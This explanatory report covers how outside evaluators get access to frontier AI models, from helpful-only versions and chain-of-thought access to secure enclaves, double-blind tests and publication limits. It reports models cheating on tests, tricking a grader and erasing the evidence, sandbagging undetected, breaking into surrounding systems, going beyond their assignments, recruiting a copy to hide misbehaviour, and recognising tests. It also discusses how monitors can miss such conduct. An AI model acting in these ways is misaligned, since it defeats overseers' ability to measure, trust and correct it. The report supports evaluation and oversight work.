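Some invited evaluators can only send the model questions and read its answers, as any customer can. Others can read its reasoning, retrain it or examine the calculations inside it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) sorts access into levels. Black-box access is limited to asking questions and studying the answers. Gray-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, and white-box access covers its weights, architecture and all activations (the numbers it computes while working on an answer). A separate category, outside-the-box access, covers source code, training data and the developer's own test results.

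Stephen Casper, Carson Ezell and colleagues used the same categories in *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). Two years later, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*, outsiders often still had only black-box access, and deeper access was rare and up to the developer.

### Questions through an interface

An ordinary account lets an evaluator check which dangerous answers customers could get, but it is a poor way to measure what the model can do. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) gives two reasons: safeguards can hide the upper limit of a model's ability, and limits on the number of prompts can leave the evaluator with too few answers for a reliable result. When a model declines to explain how to grow a virus, the evaluator can't tell whether it could have done so without the safeguards.

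### A version without safeguards

Filters run alongside a model, so an engineer can switch them off. Refusals are harder to remove because the model learned them in training. Developers therefore make a separate "helpful-only" version that answers almost everything.

One of OpenAI's own tests gives an idea of how much refusals can lower a model's score. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes 156 questions about mistakes in laboratory procedures, based on unpublished methods that scientists had used themselves. Astra scored 48%, or 63% after an adjustment for refusals. Both scores are above OpenAI's warning threshold of 36.4%, but if the threshold had been 55%, refusals would have kept the unadjusted score below it. The adjusted score is an estimate, since nobody knows how the model would have done on the questions it refused.

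Evaluators can ask a helpful-only version those questions. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risks, received one before Astra's release, along with an ordinary pre-release version and two versions with safeguards. In one test, the helpful-only model had to complete six tasks that involved rebuilding biological AI models from published papers. It reached 83% of the published performance, compared with 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks.

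A helpful-only version of a model doesn't always score higher than the ordinary version. When OpenAI asked Astra to predict how mutations affect a human protein, the ordinary version scored 0.40 and the helpful-only version 0.35. On a test about how coronaviruses enter cells, the helpful-only version did slightly better. An evaluator that wants to measure the full extent of a model's abilities should therefore test both.

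Switching off safeguards also exposes behaviour they would otherwise block. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built tests in which a model could break into surrounding systems instead of solving a very hard task. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried this in 56% of the tests that imitated the original benchmark, while Astra never did. If the safeguards had blocked Sol's attempts, an evaluator looking only at the outcome might have concluded that both models behaved well.

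### The model's written reasoning

Developers usually show customers a summary of the model's chain of thought, or none of it. An evaluator with the full text can see how the model arrived at an answer and whether its score reflects its ability. For example, the text can show that a model failed because it refused or held back rather than because the task was too hard.

Scores can also be too high. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then used a different published flaw that it had memorized. The attack earned full marks, but OpenAI suspects that such memorization inflated the result.

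Access to reasoning becomes more valuable as models get better at recognising tests. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Its actions will then look the same as those of a model that always behaves well, so running more of the same tests won't help. If the model's written reasoning says that the situation looks like a test, the evaluator can give its good behaviour less weight. OpenAI tracks this kind of reasoning, in which a model considers how it will be graded, rewarded or monitored.

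This could matter for the tests of Astra's behaviour. Astra did not take the bait in OpenAI's tests. But on 28 September the AI Security Institute reported that in its simulations Astra made unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models had. According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, the model went beyond its assignment in a minority of cases even when the instructions made the limits explicit. The results may differ because the two sets of tests put the model in different situations. Astra may also have recognised OpenAI's bait, and its written reasoning would be the first place to look for evidence of that.

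But written reasoning is becoming less reliable as evidence. OpenAI tested whether models could follow instructions about the form of their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words or alternating upper- and lower-case letters. For reasoning of about 1,000 tokens, Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. A model that can control its reasoning in this way might also be able to leave out incriminating information. Astra's reasoning is already shorter than Sol's and includes less of that information.

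*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* finds that, without written reasoning, the model can handle tasks that take a person about 30 minutes. OpenAI has seen no sign that Astra can conceal the reasoning it needs for harder tasks. When OpenAI told the model to secretly sabotage a simulated copy of OpenAI's systems, a specialised monitor with access to both its reasoning and its actions caught almost every attempt. Monitors with access only to the reasoning missed many more, so evaluators need a full record of the model's actions as well as its reasoning.

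### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a model means training it further on a small set of examples. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* counts fine-tuning as grey-box access. It is useful against sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, which evaluators may not detect by reading the model's reasoning. When OpenAI told Astra to sandbag, the model did so without being caught, even by monitors designed to detect it.

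Training a model on correct solutions may restore a hidden ability. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Ryan Greenblatt, Fabien Roger and colleagues trained models to perform badly unless the prompt contained a password, then fine-tuned them on good demonstrations without the password. A few demonstrations were often enough to restore the full ability.

Fine-tuning can also show how much work it would take to remove a model's refusals. This matters most if the developer plans to publish the weights, or if someone might steal them. The evaluator needs a fine-tuning service without the usual filters, which may reject the examples the test requires.

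### Activations and weights

An evaluator that can read a model's activations may find evidence of things the model never wrote down. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* describes a case that Anthropic found in one of its models. The model decided that a cryptographic puzzle was too hard, tricked the program that checked its answer, and designed the trick to erase itself. While it ran the cleanup commands, its activations showed patterns that researchers associate with strategic manipulation. The commands alone would have been ambiguous, because honest programmers delete temporary files too. The activations made an innocent explanation less likely but didn't rule it out, since researchers can mislabel such patterns.

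White-box access also includes gradients, which show how small changes to the input or the weights would affect the output. A tester can use gradients to search systematically for a prompt that gets past the model's refusals.

Evaluators that hold the weights can run the model on their own computers. They can fine-tune it as they like, switch off individual parts to see what changes, and repeat a test on the same model a year later. They don't have to ask the developer for permission to run more prompts, and the developer can't watch the tests. Researchers routinely study open-weight models this way. The weights of an unreleased frontier model are among its developer's most valuable secrets, so a developer is more likely to allow deep inspection on its own protected hardware than to hand over a copy.

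### Time, computing budget and model version

Even an evaluator with the weights can get a misleadingly low result if it has too little time or computing power. In February 2026, AISI used tests with a limit of 2.5 million tokens to estimate how fast AI hacking ability was growing, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated network, used 73.1 million tokens. A 2.5-million-token limit would have stopped that run about 3% of the way through, and the evaluator would have recorded a failure.

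Evaluators also need time for repeated attempts. In April, the AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company. The model completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps. If its true success rate was 30% and each attempt was independent, an evaluator with time for only two attempts would have had a 49% chance of seeing no success (0.7 × 0.7). With ten attempts, that chance would be about 3%.

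Test results also depend on which version of the model the evaluator receives. Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training, and evaluators often receive one that isn't finished. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that when AISI later tested a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, it completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from three. With so few attempts, luck could account for the improvement. But the newer checkpoint also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system that no earlier model had completed, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

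Tests on an early checkpoint can make a model look less capable than the final version. They can also make its behaviour look worse, as may have happened when Apollo tested Claude Opus 4. The evaluator should therefore repeat its main tests on the final version, which requires the developer to finish training some time before release.

### Background documents

Some facts about a model are very hard to discover by testing it. The four developers that took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* described how they used and monitored AI internally and how quickly it was improving, and gave METR details of their models' architecture. From the architectural details, METR (2026) concluded that none of the companies' most capable models could carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them down. METR could not have established this limit as firmly from the models'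 answers alone, however many it collected. The limit made monitoring the written reasoning more likely to work.

METR also asks developers for written assurances about a model. It used an "assurance checklist" for its 2025 evaluation of GPT-5, and Sato, a METR employee, later said that the public report left out some of the details. An evaluator can't easily verify the answers, but a developer is more accountable if it gives a false answer in writing than if it was never asked.

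### METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

For METR's (2026) report on GPT-5.6 Sol, published on 26 June, OpenAI provided the final checkpoint, a version without refusals, and the full chain of thought. It also gave METR updated answers to the questionnaire from the *Frontier Risk Report* and instructions for connecting the model to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. METR's list of what it received does not include fine-tuning, activations, or weights.

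METR tried to measure the model's time horizon, the length of task that it completes half the time. But the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The result depended on how METR counted the cheating:

- If cheating counted as failure, the time horizon was about 11 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours.
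- If METR left out those attempts, it was 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours.
- If cheating counted as success, it was more than 270 hours, beyond the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably.

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. It still judged that Sol was not far ahead of other models at software and research tasks, based on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. METR therefore relied partly on the developer's own numbers, even though it had far more access than a customer.

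OpenAI also told METR about incidents inside the company, including some in which the model had tried to enlist another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI's monitoring had caught these incidents and that OpenAI had disclosed them. It would be more worried if a future model showed much less bad behaviour, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. METR wrote that ordinary testing before release can't settle whether a model has learned this, because doing so would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

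### AISI's Zero Energy test

For the Zero Energy test, AISI had models without cyber safeguards and had enough computing power to let them work for days. This was the access it needed to measure hacking ability. It reported the test on 1 December in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

The fictional company does sensitive commercial research. Its network has separate systems for the office, administration and research (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). Each model started on a computer connected to the network, but without a login. It had to recover the password hash, a scrambled form of the password, of the main administrator account in the research system. AISI gave no further instructions.

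Both Astra models succeeded in every run they completed. An unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the last of GPT-6 Astra's 12 runs, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack. The network had automated protection but no active defenders, and AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords because it didn't work well in the simulation. The setup error, in a router, let the models disguise their traffic as coming from inside the network and skip the first stage of the break-in. But AISI noted that better tools, a larger budget or a human guide could have improved the models' results.

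The router error weakens the claim that the models could break into a network like this from outside. It doesn't explain the gap between the models, because GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same advantage and still failed every time. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the private evaluator Irregular, also reports an improvement, with the success rate on its "hard" hacking challenges rising from 17% for Sol to 39% for GPT-6 Astra, though neither model solved any "elite" challenges.

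AISI almost certainly had GPT-6 Astra before its release on 3 September, since the system card that OpenAI published with the model included AISI's findings on its behaviour. AISI probably ran the model on Zero Energy after release, because it had suspended its most dangerous cyber tests in August and resumed most testing only around 1 October. GPT-6.2 Astra was available by 17 November, when the independent tester Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked it in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*. AISI may have tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release or in the two weeks between 17 November and the report.

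### Why developers limit access

Developers have good reasons to be careful with versions that lack safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI's production safeguards were off for testing when its models attacked Hugging Face, and that the company believes the safeguards would have prevented the attack. Outside evaluators have had accidents too. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which AI agents took sustained action against real people. AISI had given the agents internet access to imitate a real attacker's tools. The incident led AISI to suspend its most dangerous tests.

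In response, AISI restricted internet access, began monitoring its tests in real time and reviewed how it designs them, but it continued to use models without safeguards. Giving an evaluator only the ordinary version would reduce the risk of an accident, but the evaluator would learn little about what the model could do for someone who got past its safeguards or stole its weights.

Developers also want to protect commercial secrets. A competitor could learn from details of a model's architecture, or train its own model on the model's written reasoning. METR accepts this concern and thinks it valuable for developers to be able to share technical details in confidence. Confidentiality agreements make leaks less likely, though a developer still has to trust more people with each secret. For some tests, the developer could keep the secret by running the evaluator's code on its own computers and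 returning only the results. The evaluator would then need a way to check that the developer had run the right code on the right model.

Deep access also takes up the time of the developer's engineers, who have to prepare special versions, explain internal tools and answer questions, often in the busy weeks before a launch. The computing cost can be small by comparison, as the Zero Energy runs suggest. Developers could avoid some of this work by preparing standard access for all evaluators, as OpenAI did when it wrote its Codex setup guide for outside testers.

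## Keeping the model and the tests secret

A developer that runs an evaluator's tests on its own computers keeps its model safe but can see the tests. If it gives the evaluator a copy of the model instead, the tests stay secret but the model may not. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, either the developer or the evaluator had to accept one of these risks in every evaluation before 2026. OpenMined is a non-profit that develops software for working with other people's private data.

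The developer mainly has to protect the weights, because anyone who copied them would have the model without paying to train it.

The evaluator has to protect its questions because a model trained on them would score higher even if its abilities hadn't changed. In a test of safeguards, the model might learn to refuse those particular requests and still answer similar ones, so it would look safer than it was. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found strong evidence of leaked test questions in about half of 31 models. The finding shows how easily test questions get into training data, but not that any company broke a promise of confidentiality, because the questions were public maths problems that a developer can collect from the web without noticing.

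Some government tests contain classified information that most of the developer's staff are not legally allowed to read, so a promise not to train on the test questions isn't enough.

### Remote access

In the simplest arrangement, the evaluator sends prompts over the internet to a model that stays on the developer's servers. The developer has to trust the evaluator to keep its login secure, especially if the login gives access to a version without safeguards. The evaluator has to trust the developer more than the developer trusts it, because the developer can read the prompts.

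Evaluators have relied on contracts and "zero-logging", in which the developer's servers process prompts without keeping a record of them. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) write in a Google DeepMind announcement, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, that such measures have long kept outside testers' prompts confidential. A contract can also let the developer store prompts for a few days but forbid training on them.

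These measures require few resources, but the evaluator normally can't check whether the developer follows them. An accident is probably more likely than a deliberate breach. An engineer might turn on detailed logging to fix a crash, and months later a colleague might add the log to a training dataset. The evaluator would see only that the next model scored higher on the test.

Keeping no logs also makes it harder to notice that someone has stolen an evaluator's password and is using the version without safeguards. The developer can still record when an account sends prompts and how many it sends, without storing their content. Those records might expose a careless thief, but not one who used the account as an evaluator would.

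Tests of AI agents reveal more to the developer than a list of questions would. An agent reads files and the results of commands as it works, and when evaluators use the model remotely, all of this passes through the developer's servers. In April 2026, AISI reported on a test in which it placed OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox (a sealed-off test environment). Despite AISI's precautions, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. A developer that stored everything such an agent read could learn the same things.

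The developer also depends on the evaluator's security. The Australian government's *Securing AI testing environments*, published on 12 November 2026, advises testers to give agents few permissions and login credentials that expire quickly, and to practise shutting a test down. By 1 October AISI, with support from the National Cyber Security Centre, had finished only the first phase of the security work that followed its own incident.

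### Work on the developer's premises

Evaluators who need to see secret documents or internal systems can visit the developer's offices, as METR and Redwood Research did for six days at OpenAI. The developer can make visitors use its computers, block their internet access, and check what they take away, but it still has to trust them not to repeat what they remember.

Trask and colleagues write that evaluators tend to get direct access to a model's weights only if they have close ties to the developer, such as working as its employees. They know of no outside evaluator that has received an unencrypted copy of a frontier model's weights so that it could keep its test questions secret.

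A visit to the developer protects its secrets better than the evaluator's, because the developer could copy any tests run on its machines. The visitors also have to trust that they are seeing the systems the company really uses. A visit takes more staff time on both sides than remote access, and because it ends on an agreed date, an evaluator that later thinks of another test needs a new invitation.

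### Government facilities and cleared staff

A classified test has to be run where the classified material is kept, so the developer or its cloud provider installs a copy of the model on computers that the government has approved for classified work. Only people with the right security clearance use it. The NSA's hacking benchmark raises the same problem because its questions and pass mark are secret.

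The developer must trust the government, and any contractor running the computers, not to leak or misuse the model, and the government must trust the developer's cleared staff with its secrets. Few AI engineers have a security clearance, which requires a background check that can take months. Approved computers are separate from the public internet, so installing each new version takes extra work.

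In the United States, some of these facilities run on commercial clouds. On 30 June 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency responsible for the American nuclear stockpile, announced a cloud environment set up with Amazon Web Services. The environment can hold Secret/Restricted Data, a classification that covers nuclear weapons design. NNSA (2026) presented it as part of modernising the agency's own computing, but testers who wanted to give a model real weapons data would need an environment of this kind.

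A facility like this can fail in the usual way, when a cleared employee steals something. Its security can also keep results from the people who need them. If the findings are classified, the engineers who could fix the model may learn that it failed but not which answer was dangerous or why.

### The nuclear tests of Claude

NNSA and Anthropic faced this problem when they tested whether Anthropic's Claude models could help someone build a nuclear weapon. Anthropic can't judge this alone because the necessary knowledge is secret. NNSA has that knowledge but can't freely share it. Even telling Anthropic that one of Claude's answers was correct could reveal a secret.

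NNSA began testing Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024 and later moved on to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). Anthropic used its partnership with Amazon Web Services for the work, and believed this was the first time anyone had used a frontier model in a top-secret environment. Both models were already on sale, but the same arrangement would work for an unreleased model.

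After a year of testing, the two sides began to build a classifier, a separate AI system that labels conversations as harmful or harmless. Anthropic described the process in August 2025. NNSA wrote a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. It kept the list at a classification level that Anthropic's team was allowed to read. Anthropic built the classifier from the list and used example prompts from NNSA to generate hundreds of artificial test prompts. It ran these through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, which checked whether the labels were right. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier and repeated the process.

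The artificial prompts protected Anthropic's secrets too, because the company didn't have to show its customers' conversations to a government agency. In the preliminary test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and did not flag any harmless ones.

Real conversations were harder to classify. The classifier wrongly flagged some that were only about news from the Middle East, until a second system reviewed several flagged conversations together and classed them as harmless. But the classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's own safety testers, who didn't know it was running.

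The classifier can use only information that NNSA was able to declassify or share at a lower classification level, so it may miss a question that looks dangerous only to someone who knows a particular secret. It detects what a conversation is about but doesn't measure Claude's nuclear knowledge. Anthropic's account includes the classifier's scores but not NNSA's findings about the models' nuclear knowledge.

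This approach suits subjects where experts can describe suspicious requests without revealing much. It would be harder to use for hacking, because attackers and defenders often ask the same questions.

### How protected hardware works

Evaluators and developers can also use a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer that even the computer's owner can't look into. Both sides put their secrets into the enclave, which runs the test and sends out only the results they agreed on. Trask and colleagues describe the technology in detail. In outline, it works like this:

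1. **Isolated memory.** When the enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory. The key never leaves the chip, so an administrator who copied the memory would get only scrambled data.
2. **Measurement.** As each piece of software loads, the system computes its hash, a short number that serves as a fingerprint. Changing even one character of the software would produce a different hash. The measurements cover everything from the basic start-up software to the test program.
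3. **Attestation.** The chip signs the list of hashes with a private key derived from secrets that the manufacturer built into it. The manufacturer's certificate confirms that the signature came from a genuine chip. The signed report also includes a random number chosen by whoever asked for it, so nobody can pass off an old report as new.
4. **Release of keys.** The developer and the evaluator each compare the hashes with the ones they expected. If they match, the developer sends its encrypted model and the evaluator sends its encrypted tests, with keys that only this enclave can use.
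5. **Limited output.** The enclave runs the program that both sides have approved, sends the agreed results to the agreed recipients, and shuts down. The temporary key disappears with it.

The hashes are useful only if each side knows what software they stand for. Ideally, the source code is public and anyone can rebuild the same program from it and get the same hash. Otherwise, an evaluator can use the hash to confirm that the program hasn't changed, but the program could still have been written to send the tests to the developer.

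This is difficult when the software is also secret. A developer may not want to show the code that runs its model, and an evaluator may not want to show how it scores answers. Trask and colleagues suggest hiding parts of the code but allowing the hidden parts to use only functions from an approved list, which would include mathematical operations, for example, but nothing that can send data over a network. The other side can then accept the code without reading all of it.

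With an enclave, the developer and evaluator need to trust each other less, but both have to trust the chip's manufacturer and assume that it won't collude with the cloud provider. Whoever rents the enclave can switch it off but has no other special power over it.

What the enclave releases also affects secrecy. A single score reveals little about the model or the questions, but the evaluator can't check a surprising score without reading the answers. If the enclave releases every answer, the evaluator can check the grading, but the developer has to accept revealing more about its model.

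### The pilots of 2024 and 2026

OpenMined tried this with Anthropic and staff from AISI in 2024. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that neither organisation risked anything valuable. GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's secret models, and five rows from a biology dataset stood in for AISI's secret questions. The enclave ran on an Nvidia H100, a graphics chip widely used for AI, in Microsoft's cloud.

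A researcher first wrote the test using fake versions of the model and the data. Both organisations then reviewed and approved the code, and the enclave ran it on those fake versions. The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call. Transferring the files, running the test and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, and people spent the rest agreeing on what to run. Participants asked for something simpler, like the lock icon that shows a website is secure.

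The pilot showed that two organisations could operate the system together, but it didn't show that either would trust the system with a real secret. The researcher could also see the model's architecture, which didn't matter for GPT-2 but would matter for a new Claude model.

On 27 August 2026 Google DeepMind announced that it had used a similar system for two tests of a proprietary model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. In one, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, used questions from MLCommons, an organisation that develops benchmarks. The questions covered subjects such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, and no model had ever processed them. In the other, Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own secret prompts, meant to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore. The system hid the weights from the evaluators, and the prompts and answers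 from Google. AVERI's staff decrypted the answers to its test and graded them.

This time both sides had secrets to protect, but the model was small and Google was already selling it to the public. It fitted on one H100 chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, would need 25 such chips for its weights alone. Trask and colleagues next want to extend the system to many connected machines. The 2024 team had warned that this creates another way for secrets to leak, because the timing of messages between chips could reveal something about the model.

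The protection against Google was weaker than the term "double-blind" suggests. Some of the code that ran Gemini was proprietary, and replacing it with public code would have taken too much work, so AVERI agreed to let it run without fully inspecting it. Outsiders couldn't rebuild the operating system exactly, because the process used private signing keys. Google owned the model and ran the cloud, and its services also signed and checked the attestation that the cloud was running the right software. The system made it much less likely that prompts would end up in a log by accident, but an evaluator that suspected Google of cheating would still have had to trust the company on several important points.

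Trask and colleagues cite Nvidia, the chip's maker, as putting the loss in computing performance at less than 5%. As in 2024, they found that legal agreements and code review were the main bottleneck. Some of that work may become quicker with practice. NIST is working with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both sides' secrets, and plans to use the results in voluntary standards.

### Weaknesses in the hardware and software

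Researchers have repeatedly found ways to get secrets out of enclaves. In a side-channel attack, the attacker infers the protected data from signs such as how long an operation takes. Other attacks disturb the chip so that it makes a mistake, or mislead it about which part of the memory it is using. Many of these attacks require physical access to the machine or control of the software around the enclave, and a developer or cloud provider may have both.

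Manufacturers can fix some of these flaws with updates. The attestation includes the version of the chip's internal software, so an evaluator can refuse to use a machine with a known weakness, but this check can't catch flaws nobody has reported yet.

Mistakes in the surrounding software can be just as serious. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes the security firm Trail of Bits' review of an enclave system that WhatsApp uses for AI, and explains how the problems were fixed. The firm found 28 problems, including eight severe ones that could have let attackers bypass the privacy protections. In one case, the system loaded some settings after taking the fingerprint. A dishonest employee at Meta, which owns WhatsApp, could have used those settings to load harmful code, and the attestation would still have looked correct.

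So a valid attestation can be true and still mislead. *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) makes the general point that attestation confirms the intended software is running, but does not rule out flaws or hidden back doors in it. This is also a reason to doubt an idea from Trask and colleagues, who speculate that an enclave could stop a model that tampered with its own test because the fingerprint would no longer match. That would work only if the system kept measuring the relevant software during the test.

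Two security firms have examined the technology used in the Google pilot. Google commissioned a 2025 assessment of Confidential Space, its enclave system, from NCC Group. The resulting *Public Report* (NCC Group, 2025) found no major vulnerabilities, but the version tested used an independent service from Intel to check the attestation, while the pilot relied on Google's own service. CENSUS tested the type of Google machine used in the pilot and found that the basic isolation and attestation worked as intended. It also found that some of the low-level software had no public source code and that some stored keys could not be revoked.

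This is probably good enough for most test questions, since the usual alternative is to send them to the developer as plain text. Weights need stronger protection, because a thief has to succeed only once and the developer can't make a stolen copy useless. A developer would reasonably want to keep its most valuable model in a data centre it controls, even if the model runs inside an enclave. That protects the model from outsiders but gives the developer physical access to the machine that holds the evaluator's tests.

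### Proof that the tested model is the released one

Evaluators often test a version of a model that differs from the one customers later receive. A hash of the weights can show whether two copies are identical without revealing anything useful about the weights. If an evaluator publishes the hash of an open-weight model it has tested, anyone who downloads the model can check that it's the version the evaluator tested.

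Customers of a closed model never see its weights, so the developer could publish the correct hash and still run a different model on its servers. To rule this out, the developer would need to use protected hardware both for the test and for serving customers.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a small system that does this. During the test, an enclave computes the hashes of the model, the test program and the questions. It signs a record linking these hashes to the final score and publishes it in a public log. When the developer later puts the model into service, a new enclave fetches that record, computes the hash of the model it has received, and runs the model only if its hash matches the one in the record. A customer can then get a signed statement with each answer, linking it to the model and its test score. If the answer is dangerous, the customer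 can show a regulator that it came from a model that had passed the test.

The prototype ran a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1 on Amazon's enclaves, which couldn't use graphics chips. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, compared with $2.61 on ordinary processors without an enclave and $0.12 on a graphics chip. Schnabl and colleagues expect a production system with suitable graphics chips to cost about five times as much as one without protection, a far higher overhead than Nvidia's figure of 5%.

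The model also had to be compressed to fit into the enclave. The system can produce a signed record that the compressed version came from the original, and Schnabl and colleagues treat a test of the compressed version as a valid approximation. But the record proves only where the compressed version came from, not that it performs as well as the original. On a general knowledge test, it got 51.4% of the questions right, compared with 58.9% for the original.

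Helpful-only models raise the same problem. Their extra training changes the weights, so a helpful-only model's hash cannot match the released model's. An evaluator that used one to measure dangerous abilities would need a record of how the developer made both versions from the same original. It would also need to judge whether the extra training had changed anything besides the refusals.

Products built on identical weights can still differ, because the developer's instructions to the model, the filters around it and the tools it can use all affect what customers can do with it. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft service that publishes the approved versions of the model, the software that runs it and its standing instructions. For a test of safeguards, the fingerprint would also have to cover the filters. Otherwise, the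 developer could switch off a filter after launch and the fingerprint would still match.

The protected hardware could also confirm properties other than identity. *CACTEE* (Akkus and Rimac, 2026) presents a system that issues certificates about the properties of a secret model or dataset, which outsiders can check without seeing the model or data. Such a certificate might confirm a test score, but the score would still be only as informative as the test. If a model deliberately underperformed, the certificate for its low score would still be valid.

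Developers update their models often, and any change to the weights produces a new hash. The hash doesn't show whether the update corrected a minor fault or taught the model to write malware. A developer could rerun an automated test in an enclave after every update and publish the new hash with the new score. Experts need weeks to try to break the safeguards, so the developer couldn't have them repeat that work after every update. Between rounds of expert testing, customers would have to rely on the developer's description of what it had changed.

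## Who decides what may be published

After a test, the evaluator knows things about the model that future users don't, but it may not be free to publish them. It may have signed a contract with the developer that restricts publication. The results may also contain trade secrets or classified information, and some details could help an attacker. Different parties can lift each of these restrictions, so permission from one is often not enough. For example, if the NSA classified a result about an OpenAI model, OpenAI's consent wouldn't be enough to make it public.

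### Nondisclosure agreements and company review

An evaluator that signs a nondisclosure agreement promises to keep what it learns confidential. The agreement may cover the model's architecture, its launch date or even the fact that a test took place. The developer can release the evaluator from the promise, for a single fact or altogether. Otherwise the evaluator has to wait until the agreement expires or the information becomes public some other way.

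Government evaluators may have to accept such terms too. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), the American framework for testing hacking ability should include nondisclosure requirements for agencies that receive a model. An agency could therefore need the developer's consent to publish even an unclassified result.

An agreement can also give the developer the right to review a draft. If the developer may only comment, the evaluator keeps control of the text. If the developer may delete confidential material, the two sides can disagree about what counts as confidential. If the developer must approve the whole report, it can prevent publication by never replying. The developer can waive any of these rights, but an evaluator that dislikes them should object before the test, while it can still decline to do it.

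METR has given companies different degrees of control over what it publishes. Its 2025 report on GPT-5 disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text because OpenAI had shared sensitive information. METR added that this wasn't true of the other reports then on its website. OpenAI could redact non-public information from the Hugging Face report, and the companies in the *Frontier Risk Report* had a say in how METR used their non-public information. METR seems to give a company more control over the text when the company shares more confidential information.

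That may be a reasonable trade, but readers can't tell whether a deleted passage described the model's architecture or an embarrassing failure. METR discloses the review terms, which helps because readers at least learn who could change the report. An evaluator could also state whether the company had asked it to change any conclusions.

### Trade secrets and classified information

Trade secret law can apply even without a contract. In the United States, information is a trade secret if it is valuable because competitors don't know it and its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A model's architecture easily meets this test. It is less clear that a finding such as "the model helped our testers plan an attack" meets it, because the developer would have to explain what a competitor could gain from the finding. The owner can consent to publication, and a court can rule that the information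 was never a trade secret.

Federal employees also risk prosecution under the Trade Secrets Act, which makes it a crime for them to release a company's trade secrets without legal authority. Another federal law protects anyone who reveals a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected violation of law, but not someone who posts the secret online.

Only the government can classify information. The official who classified a piece of information can declassify it, as can that official's superiors and ultimately the president. President Obama's 2009 order on classification allows officials to classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls. METR's findings from its own tests would therefore not normally be classified, but the NSA's benchmark results are. The order also forbids officials to classify information just to avoid embarrassment,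 though outsiders can rarely check whether officials comply.

In a letter to two White House officials, Republican senator Ted Budd interprets Executive Order 14409 as letting the NSA director decide when to share classified assessments with developers and researchers (Budd, 2026). A researcher who received an assessment would still need a security clearance and couldn't publish it.

### Requests for official records

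Anyone can ask a US agency for its records under the Freedom of Information Act, but the act has nine exemptions. Four of them are especially relevant to AI testing:

- Exemption 1 covers properly classified information. The government can lift it by declassifying the record.
- Exemption 3 covers information that another law requires or allows the agency to withhold. If that law leaves the agency no choice, only Congress can change this.
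- Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information. In practice, the company that supplied the information can lift it by consenting.
- Exemption 5 covers internal advice and legally privileged communications. The government can often choose to release these anyway.

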